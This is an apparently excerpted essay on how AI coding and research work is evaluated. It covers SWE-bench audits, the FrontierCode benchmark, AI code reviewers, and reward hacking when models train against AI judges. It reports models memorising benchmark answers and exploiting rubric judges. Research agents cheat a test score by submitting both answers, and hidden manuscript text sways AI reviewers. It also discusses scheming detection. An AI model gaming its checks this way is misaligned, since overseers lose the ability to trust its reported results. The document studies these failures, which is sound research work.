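The adjustment makes sense if maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never approve a bad one. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 changes are good. The maintainers approve 34 of them, and dividing by 0.68 gives the correct score of 50%. But if they also approve 10 of the 50 bad changes, the adjusted score is 44 / 68, or 65%, which is too high. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 changes. The true approval rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so a raw score of 34% could become anything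 from 43% to 63%.

Only part of the gap reflects taste. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but rejected others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem, which are ordinary faults that the tests had missed. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

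The study has other limits. The problems were old, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change. They may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the 68% too high. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better prompting or a round of feedback might close much of the gap. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write, and this may have made the models look better.

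### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, although three experts had checked each one before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

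In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description. In one case, a human programmer had fixed three faults in a single change, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

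OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so a better model had little room to score higher.

Some models could pass unfair tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix for at least one problem.

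OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Both benchmarks took their tests from real projects. Programmers had written each test to check one change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. The tests were not designed to accept every good solution. Someone has to judge whether a test is fair, and that judgment can be wrong too.

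### Turning a maintainer's taste into checks

FrontierCode is designed to measure aspects of code quality that ordinary tests leave out. Cognition, the company that made it, recruited more than 20 maintainers to write tasks based on their own projects and specify what they would require before merging a change. Each of the 150 tasks in the original version took over 40 hours of work.

The maintainer divides the requirements into blocking and non-blocking criteria. A solution must meet the blocking criteria to be merged. These include correct behaviour and, in the logging task, sending whole messages through the helper. Non-blocking criteria, such as style and readability, are ones the maintainer would like met but might not insist on. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, with the weights fixed so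 that a judge's priorities don't drift.

| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt if a good solution uses different names |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | The project's own build and style commands |
| Are the agent's own tests any use? | They must fail on the original code, before the fix |
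| Does it touch only what it needs to? | Limits on which files can change and by how much, sometimes with a language model checking where the edits fall |
| Is it well designed and readable? | A language model grades it against a written question |

The check on the agent's tests is clever because a test that passes on the broken code can't have detected the fault. But a test can fail on the broken code for a trivial reason. In the logging task, any test that calls `LOG_WARNING` will fail because the helper doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing useful about the helper's output.

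The maintainers then test their own criteria by playing a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to pass with a solution they know is wrong. They also write a valid solution that differs from the reference answer, to see whether the criteria unfairly reject it. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for other ways to cheat the criteria. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere in the announcement they say the 81% includes wrong rejections too.

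Finally, the maintainer writes four solutions of different quality, and their scores have to spread across the range from 0 to 100%. Cognition calls this step calibration, but in the terms used here it tests discrimination, because nobody states a probability. It also tests whether the maintainer's criteria reproduce the maintainer's own ranking of these solutions. Experienced reviewers and Cognition's researchers then check the task, which should catch eccentric or unclear criteria. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer of the same project would block the same solutions.

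The logging example shows why such a figure would matter. Claude's version gets a zero for a fault that has no effect yet, but another maintainer might merge it and ask for a tidier version later. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their projects had already merged, so maintainers probably don't all draw the line between blocking and non-blocking faults in the same place.

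Maintainers don't always endorse past decisions when they look more closely. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the new version's tasks, up from 60% in the original. An AI agent checking the tasks found a security hole in one merged change. FrontierCode therefore measures whether code meets a maintainer's considered standard, which can be stricter than the one the project applied at the time.

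The grading by language models is harder to assess because it makes the score partly an AI reviewer's judgment, and AI reviewers of research papers agree with each other much more than with people. If the grader is biased toward the way AI models write code, its readability scores could be too high. Comparing the grader's decisions with the maintainers' on solutions that neither had seen before would show whether this happens.

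### What the scores show

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on all three sets of FrontierCode tasks, with 51.8% on the full 150, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The announcement stressed the 13.4%, but if every task counts equally, these scores imply that the model averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50.

Scores then rose, but the benchmark changed as well:

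| Month in 2026 | Version | Best score in the maker's comparison | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.0, hardest 100 tasks | 34.3% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| July | 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | 46.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| September | 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | 53.3% | GPT-6 Astra |
| October | 1.1 | 54.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | 2.0 | 45.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

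The July figure comes from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Opus 4.8 gained 12 points between June and July although the model was the same, so a large part of the apparent progress over the summer came from the revision of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the revised benchmark gives a zero to runs that looked up the solution on the internet. That rule can only lower scores, so the gain must come from other changes to the tasks, the grading or the way the models ran.

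Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Extra blocking criteria hurt weaker models most, because a solution has to meet all of them. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently, it will pass 59% of tasks with five criteria and 48% of tasks with seven. If it meets each one only 75% of the time, its pass rate falls by almost half, from 24% to 13%. The real scores spread out in a similar way. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

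Cognition sells coding agents and trains its own models, so it has an interest in how its benchmark ranks them. Pan and colleagues write that the company also uses the principles behind FrontierCode in training. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that its newest model scored 50.0% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1, and was 64% cheaper. On version 2.0, the model scored 23.9% and dropped from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared.

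The drop in SWE-2's score doesn't seem to come from its having learned to satisfy the old version's criteria. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. If the extra training had only taught SWE-2 to satisfy the older criteria, that lead should have shrunk. The drop is also some evidence that Cognition doesn't design the benchmark to flatter its own model.

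Outsiders can't check this thoroughly. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, and Epoch AI takes its scores from Cognition's data. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish audit results, the hidden requirements behind its tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A private benchmark could do most of this without releasing the tasks, for example by letting independent maintainers regrade a random sample.

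### Do people agree about readable code, and does it matter later?

Programmers agree about code quality to some extent. In *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020), Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner had 70 professionals judge how easy Java code would be to maintain. The professionals disagreed significantly in 17% of cases and seemed to care most about whether they could understand the code.

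Simple features can predict much of what people call readable. Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, had 120 people rate 100 short pieces of code. They built a formula from features such as line length, and it predicted the ratings better than the average human rater did. Goldberg's equations similarly beat the clinicians they imitated, though those were tested against an outside diagnosis. The readability formula's scores for real projects also correlated with how often the code changed and how many defects it had.

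But code that looks readable may not be easier to understand. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino and colleagues (2017) asked 46 people to work out what several pieces of code did, and recorded how long they took and how much they understood. None of the measures the researchers tried, including measures of readability, captured how understandable the code was.

Evidence also conflicts on whether low-quality code is harder to maintain. In *Code Red* (2022), Tornhill and Borg compared files in 39 commercial projects. Files that an automated tool rated as low quality had 15 times as many defects as those it rated as high quality, and resolving an issue in them took 124% more time. The tool is a product of CodeScene, a company that Tornhill founded. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2013), Sjøberg and colleagues hired six developers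 to change four Java systems that all did the same job. The study covered 12 "code smells", which are supposed signs of bad design such as overgrown classes. None of the 12 was associated with extra effort after the analysis accounted for each file's size and number of changes.

Size may explain part of the conflict. A long file has more room for defects and takes longer to read, so a quality score that penalises length will predict trouble even if its other components predict nothing. Six developers are also too few to rule out small effects. Both studies used automated measures, so they give only indirect evidence about whether an experienced maintainer's judgment predicts later problems. A sensible minimum for an AI code reviewer would be to predict those problems better than a forecast based on file size and past changes.

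### How good are AI models at reviewing code?

An AI code reviewer reads a proposed change and lists what is wrong with it. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng et al., 2025) tested such reviewers on 1,000 real proposed changes. The reviewers did poorly overall, and the specialised tools among them were better at detecting code that didn't work than at finding other kinds of problem. This is similar to AI reviews of papers, where models do best at laborious checks.

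A harder test is to look for bugs when nothing points to them. Huryn runs a public test in which 43 models have searched two working programs for 105 bugs. Most are real bugs that the programs' developers had introduced and later fixed, and Huryn put them back. The programs still pass all their own tests, so a model has to find the bugs by reading and reasoning.

Scoring a reviewer only on how many bugs it finds rewards it for raising as many complaints as possible, so its false-alarm rate should be measured too. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed changes contain a serious bug. If a reviewer flags 8 of those 10 but also 20% of the other 90, it raises 18 false alarms, and only 8 of its 26 warnings, or 31%, are right. If it attached 80% confidence to each warning, it would be badly overconfident, and programmers would soon learn to ignore it.

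OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives some idea of both kinds of error, although the AI agents reviewed benchmark tasks, not proposed changes. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 separately and judged 249 to be broken.

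The agents raised few false alarms by the engineers' standard, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. But the agents and the researcher missed at least 49 broken tasks. The engineers and agents differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions through, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. A reviewer can notice that fault only by imagining a bad solution that nobody has written.

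These figures probably make the agents look somewhat better than they are. The engineers formed their own opinion first but could then read the AI analysis, which may have brought their answers closer together. They also didn't review the 445 tasks the filter passed, so nobody knows how many broken ones it missed.

### Feedback that arrives late

Code has an advantage over research papers, because people keep using it and changing it. If a reviewer's judgment was wrong, there is a fair chance that something will eventually go wrong in a way that leaves a record. But this is more likely for some kinds of judgment than for others:

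| Judgment | What could later show it was right or wrong | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The change misses a case | A bug report, often within weeks if many people use the code | Bugs in rarely used code can stay hidden for years |
| The change touches too much | Something unrelated breaks, and the team reverts (undoes) the change | Teams also revert changes because plans have changed |
| The design will cause trouble | Later changes take longer or introduce bugs, and someone rewrites the code | Good code needs rewriting too if its purpose changes |
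| The code is hard to read | Newcomers take longer to understand it | Hardly anyone measures this, and newcomers differ in skill |
| The names or layout are ugly | Usually nothing | People get used to a style |

FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on the kind of fault in the top row. One of its new criteria covers cases where the prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby. Cognition expects a thorough agent to fix both. A reviewer who criticizes an agent for fixing only one is predicting a problem that users can confirm by running into the other bug.

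The objection to Claude's logging code is a different kind of prediction, because it comes true only if somebody changes the helper. If the chance of that is 5% each year, it is about 23% over five years. So in roughly three projects out of four, five years would pass with no sign that the maintainer was right to object. A single maintainer will see only a few such cases, but a reviewer could learn from thousands of them which assumptions tend to break.

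Rejected code gives even less feedback, since nobody runs it. Sjøberg and colleagues' method could provide that feedback without a five-year wait. Researchers could take two versions of a change that both pass the tests, one that the reviewer approved and one that it rejected, and have different programmers build the next change the project actually needed on each. If the programmers working from the rejected version took longer or introduced more bugs, the reviewer's taste would have predicted which version was harder to work with.

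## What happens when other models are trained to satisfy the reviewer?

A developer with a good AI reviewer can use its verdicts as a reward for training another model to produce research. Authors can also revise a paper until an AI reviewer rates it highly. In both cases the work has been optimized for the reviewer's verdict, and a reviewer that is well calibrated on ordinary work may not be well calibrated on work like this.

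### Selecting for error and creating it

Suppose the true quality of papers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The reviewer's error follows the same curve, independently of quality, and the score is the sum of the two. If the reviewer scores 100 papers, the top score will be about 3.5 on average, but the expected quality of that paper is only about 1.8, because the top-scoring paper is usually both better than average and overrated by the reviewer.

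The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 3.5. The expected quality of a paper with score $S$ is

$$E[Q \mid S] = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}} \times S = \frac{S}{2}$$

A calibrated reviewer therefore halves the raw score to estimate quality. This corrects for the winner's luck no matter how many papers compete. With 10,000 papers, the top raw score would be about 5.4 and that paper's expected quality about 2.7.

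The correction fails once somebody can raise the error directly. Suppose an author with an average paper discovers that the reviewer overrates papers with long lists of robustness checks, and adds enough checks to raise the error by 4 points. The paper now scores higher than the best of 100 honest ones, and the reviewer estimates its quality at 2, though its true quality is still 0.

Training can cause the same failure without any unusual scores. Suppose a model's drafts differ little in quality (variance 0.25) but a lot in how much the reviewer overrates them (variance 1.75). The scores still have a variance of 2, and the top-scoring draft of 100 still scores about 3.5, but its expected quality is now only about 0.4. Training that reinforces high-scoring drafts would mostly teach the model to do whatever makes the reviewer overrate them.

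A model can learn to exploit only the consistent part of a reviewer's error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias term. A biased reviewer with high test-retest reliability may therefore be easier to exploit than a noisy one.

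### Scores that rise while quality falls

A reward model is a model whose scores developers use to train another model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Leo Gao and colleagues continued this training for a long time. A better measure of quality than the reward model's scores rose at first and then declined.

Developers now often use rubrics instead. For each question, someone writes a list of criteria, a judge model marks which ones an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained model's answers to questions from a separate test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's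 score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

The stronger judge can also be wrong, but if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, the two scores would have moved together. Yang and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion like "well-organized".

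Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the reliability of a judge's approvals changes as another model trains to satisfy it. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and checked them with three leading models from different companies. In the medical training, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of these marks early on and 65% by the end. The judge, again GPT-4o-mini, was the same throughout, so a measurement of its accuracy at the start would have greatly overstated its accuracy later on. A typical mistake was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part.

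A stronger judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, helped a lot. The panel rejected between 15% and 21% of new marks, with no upward trend. But a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. After the medical training with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. Training made the answers more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors and other things it should avoid.

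A similar imbalance could affect paper reviews, because listing what a good paper contains is easier than listing all the ways a paper can go wrong.

### Training an idea generator on its judge

Tong and colleagues used their citation judge as a reward model for a second model, which proposes research ideas. They again used reinforcement learning, with rewards from the judge:

1. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a group of follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract.
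2. The judge compares every pair of ideas and predicts which would get more citations.
3. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

With eight ideas, for example, there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 0.71. The reward is purely relative, so a group of eight poor ideas still has a winner.

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won the majority vote 81.5% of the time. It did about as well (83.0%) on papers published after the ones used in training.

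This evaluation was only partly independent. None of the three evaluators was the judge used in training, so the result can't come entirely from that judge's quirks. But they received the same instructions as the judge, to predict which idea would get more citations, and AI reviewers tend to share preferences that people don't have. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no human rated the ideas and that nobody carried them out.

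The paper defends the evaluators by showing that their majority vote picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That is good evidence about ordinary papers. But the people who wrote those papers, unlike the generator, hadn't been trained to win an AI model's vote, so the evaluators could be less accurate on the generator's ideas.

When they trained the generator with a judge that had not been trained on citations, it still won 73.0% of the time. A 50% win rate would mean no gain, so about three quarters of the gain didn't require the citation training. Perhaps a judge can recognise better ideas without that training, or perhaps the generator learned from both judges to write abstracts that AI models rate highly.

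Human raters can help separate these explanations. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write research plans and had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans with those of the original model. Each of 100 research goals went to three experts, who preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They found its plans sounder, but less feasible and somewhat less clear about how to carry them out.

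The grader used in training was a copy of the original model. After about step 120, its scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model did not. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the grader. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts' favourable verdict applies to a model from before the scores diverged.

### Revising until the reviewer is satisfied

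*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that rewrites papers to raise their predicted citations. It first searches for a rubric whose scores predict a paper's citations in its first year. One model then edits the text, another scores the new version with the rubric, and the best version goes back for more editing. The system may change a paper's presentation but not its results.

The AI reviewer's feedback also led to papers that people found better. Three raters with machine-learning experience compared each revised paper with the original without knowing which was which, and the majority preferred the revision in 287 of 364 cases (79%).

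Rewriting raised the average rubric score by 2.98 points for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and by 1.67 for those they had clearly accepted, although the research hadn't changed. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by about 1.3 points. The increase may be real progress if the score is meant to measure how well a paper communicates, but all of it is error if an editor uses the score to judge the value of the research.

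Other systems can also improve the research itself. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent revises the code, runs new experiments and updates the manuscript over five rounds. On 30 papers that ICLR had rejected or barely accepted, the average score from the system's own AI reviewer rose by 1.16 points, from 5.37 to 6.53. The average score from another AI reviewer, which had played no part in the revisions, rose by 0.65.

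A little over half of the gain therefore remained when a different reviewer scored the papers. Both figures use each paper's best revision, so they include some luck. If a reviewer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of five equally good versions will score about 0.35 points too high on average. The outside reviewer may also share some of the first one's biases, and Vats and colleagues did not report human ratings of the revised papers.

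The kinds of weakness the agent fixed are more reassuring. It resolved 128 of 150 problems with how the research was done, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 problems with the idea. When the reviewer objected that an idea wasn't new, it usually kept objecting however many experiments the agent added. *HLER* (2026) found the same pattern in 12 economics projects. Its AI reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 over several revisions, but clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3.

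Rising scores are harder to interpret when the reviewer also decides what to accept. In the simulated conference of *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers had accepted 95% of the human-written papers by the sixth round of submission. Revision raised scores, but repeated submission alone could produce that acceptance rate. If every submission had a 40% chance of acceptance regardless of quality, about 95% of papers would get in within six attempts.

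*AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, treats higher scores on resubmitted papers as a sign of better quality. Its AI scores have a correlation of 0.43 with human decisions, but that correlation is across different papers. It doesn't show that people would also prefer the revised version of a paper when its AI score goes up.

Some authors may not bother to revise, since hidden text in manuscripts has also swayed AI reviewers, as Zhao and colleagues note.

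### Would everyone write the same paper?

If many authors revise their work to satisfy similar reviewers, the work may become more alike. In 10 of the 12 *HLER* projects, for instance, the AI reviewer requested more robustness checks in its first report. Adding robustness checks to every economics paper would do little harm, but it would be worse if all authors chose the questions and methods that one reviewer prefers.

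Experiments with AI models show that this kind of narrowing can happen. Late in training, the model in *Rubric Dropout* produced increasingly uniform, template-like answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work in parallel on one research problem, where they shared a forum and tried to improve a test score. Without further guidance, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches.

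The same experiments suggest that narrowing is avoidable. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents kept exploring a wider range of approaches and got better results. Yang and colleagues preserved more variety by changing which criteria counted at each step.

None of this measures narrowing among human authors. The nine agents were also copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so they might have had similar ideas whatever the reward. Human reviewers may also narrow research by favouring incremental work. To find out whether AI reviewers make this worse, researchers could compare the range of topics and methods in a conference's papers before and after it adopts AI review.

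### Research on AI safety

Developers plan to have AI models do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of models helps to judge whether the next is safe. The result would be a probability that the new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. People would rely on this number when deciding whether to release the model, so it needs to be calibrated.

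A developer can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause serious harm by giving it the chance, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed, and that people might discover an error only after a dangerous model has been released.

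The main reason for optimism is that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. A proof can take years to find and much less time to check. Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they think they would have needed to find those solutions themselves. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, even a copy of the original model graded well enough to improve the research plans.

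But that grader could see a rubric and a reference solution taken from a finished paper, neither of which the plan-writing model saw. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a test score that showed whether a method worked. A reviewer of new safety research may have nothing comparable to check against, and these examples don't show that evaluation is easy in that case.

The opposing argument is that training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a batch of papers contains 90 errors that reviewers each have a 90% chance of catching and 10 that they each have a 10% chance of catching. On average, they catch 82 and miss 18. Training then removes 80 of the easily caught errors. Reviewers now catch only half of the remaining 20, but they miss 10 errors instead of 18, so the research has improved even though review has become less effective.

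Training may also encourage errors that look convincing. If the number of hard-to-catch errors grows from 10 to 40, reviewers will find 13 errors instead of 82, but they will miss 37, about twice as many as at the start. Anyone who looks only at the reviews will think the research is much better. The rubric experiments show that training can both remove visible errors and create hidden ones.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

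Another problem is that a reviewer could be well calibrated on each paper and still be far too confident about a group of them, even if every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%.

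### What automated safety research has shown so far

The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* worked on how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. This resembles the problem of people supervising models that are more capable than they are. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the strong model} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}$$

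If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, and a method gets the strong model to 75%, the method has closed 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to cheat. One trick was to submit both possible answers to a test question and see which raised the score. The researchers had predicted none of the tricks, and patching them led to new ones. The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods on a larger model with the company's production system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it.

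In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had closed 26% to 96% of the gap to perfect safety scores on ten kinds of misbehaviour. Its methods also scored higher than those of 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours but, unlike Claude, couldn't test and improve their proposals.

This is strong evidence that AI models can do useful safety research when a test measures success. It gives less reason to trust a model's verdict where no such test exists. The cheating also shows that agents may exploit even a fairly objective measure.

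### Can the reviewer be kept honest?

Developers can have people audit a random sample of the newest work. Suppose a reviewer approves papers with 80% confidence, but training has reduced its accuracy on them to 60%. In an audit of 50 approved papers, about 30 would be good instead of the expected 40. A calibrated reviewer would do that badly only about once in a thousand audits. Developers have to take the papers from the latest version of the model and keep the audit results out of its training, or the model may learn to satisfy the auditors too.

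Auditors may miss the same errors as the reviewer. A stronger model can sometimes replace them, as when Goel and colleagues used one to decide when to stop training. They point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model and would need human experts.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. Over training, this gap closely tracked the three-model panel's scores and stopped shrinking at about the time those scores peaked. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to decide which answers to trust.

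Retraining the reviewer on new work can correct mistakes that people have already found. For a judge that predicts citations, though, the right answers arrive years later, and by then the generator may have learned other tricks. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly criticises rubrics that developers update during training, because the updates respond only to behaviour the model has already shown. Its method imitates an exploitative model and repairs the rubric before training starts, much as FrontierCode's maintainers try to cheat their own criteria. This should help with tricks that someone anticipates, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues anticipated none of the tricks their agents used.

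Averaging scores from several different reviewers reduces what a model can gain by exploiting one reviewer's quirks. In the example at the start, averaging three reviewers with independent errors would raise the expected quality of the top paper from 1.8 to 2.2. A trick that adds 4 points to one reviewer's score would add only 1.3 to the average, but it would still add 4 if it worked on all three. That is a serious possibility because AI reviewers have so much in common.

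Yang and colleagues got some of the benefit of variety from a single judge by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. Late in training on science questions, the stronger judge gave an average score of 57.4% when half of the criteria were dropped, compared with 50.4% when none were. The method slowed the decline, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

The reviewer could also abstain on work unlike anything in the set used to calibrate it. Abstaining only when confidence is low won't be enough, because the reviewer may be more confident about work that exploits its biases. Unusually high scores can be a clue. In the example, only about one ordinary paper in 400 would score above 4, so ten such papers among 100 submissions should make an editor suspicious. But this check would miss the model whose drafts varied mainly in how much the reviewer overrated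 them, because it produced a normal range of scores.

Abstention also disadvantages original work, because it is unfamiliar too. If the human review that follows is slower or stricter, authors will have a reason to make their papers look familiar, which would add to the narrowing.
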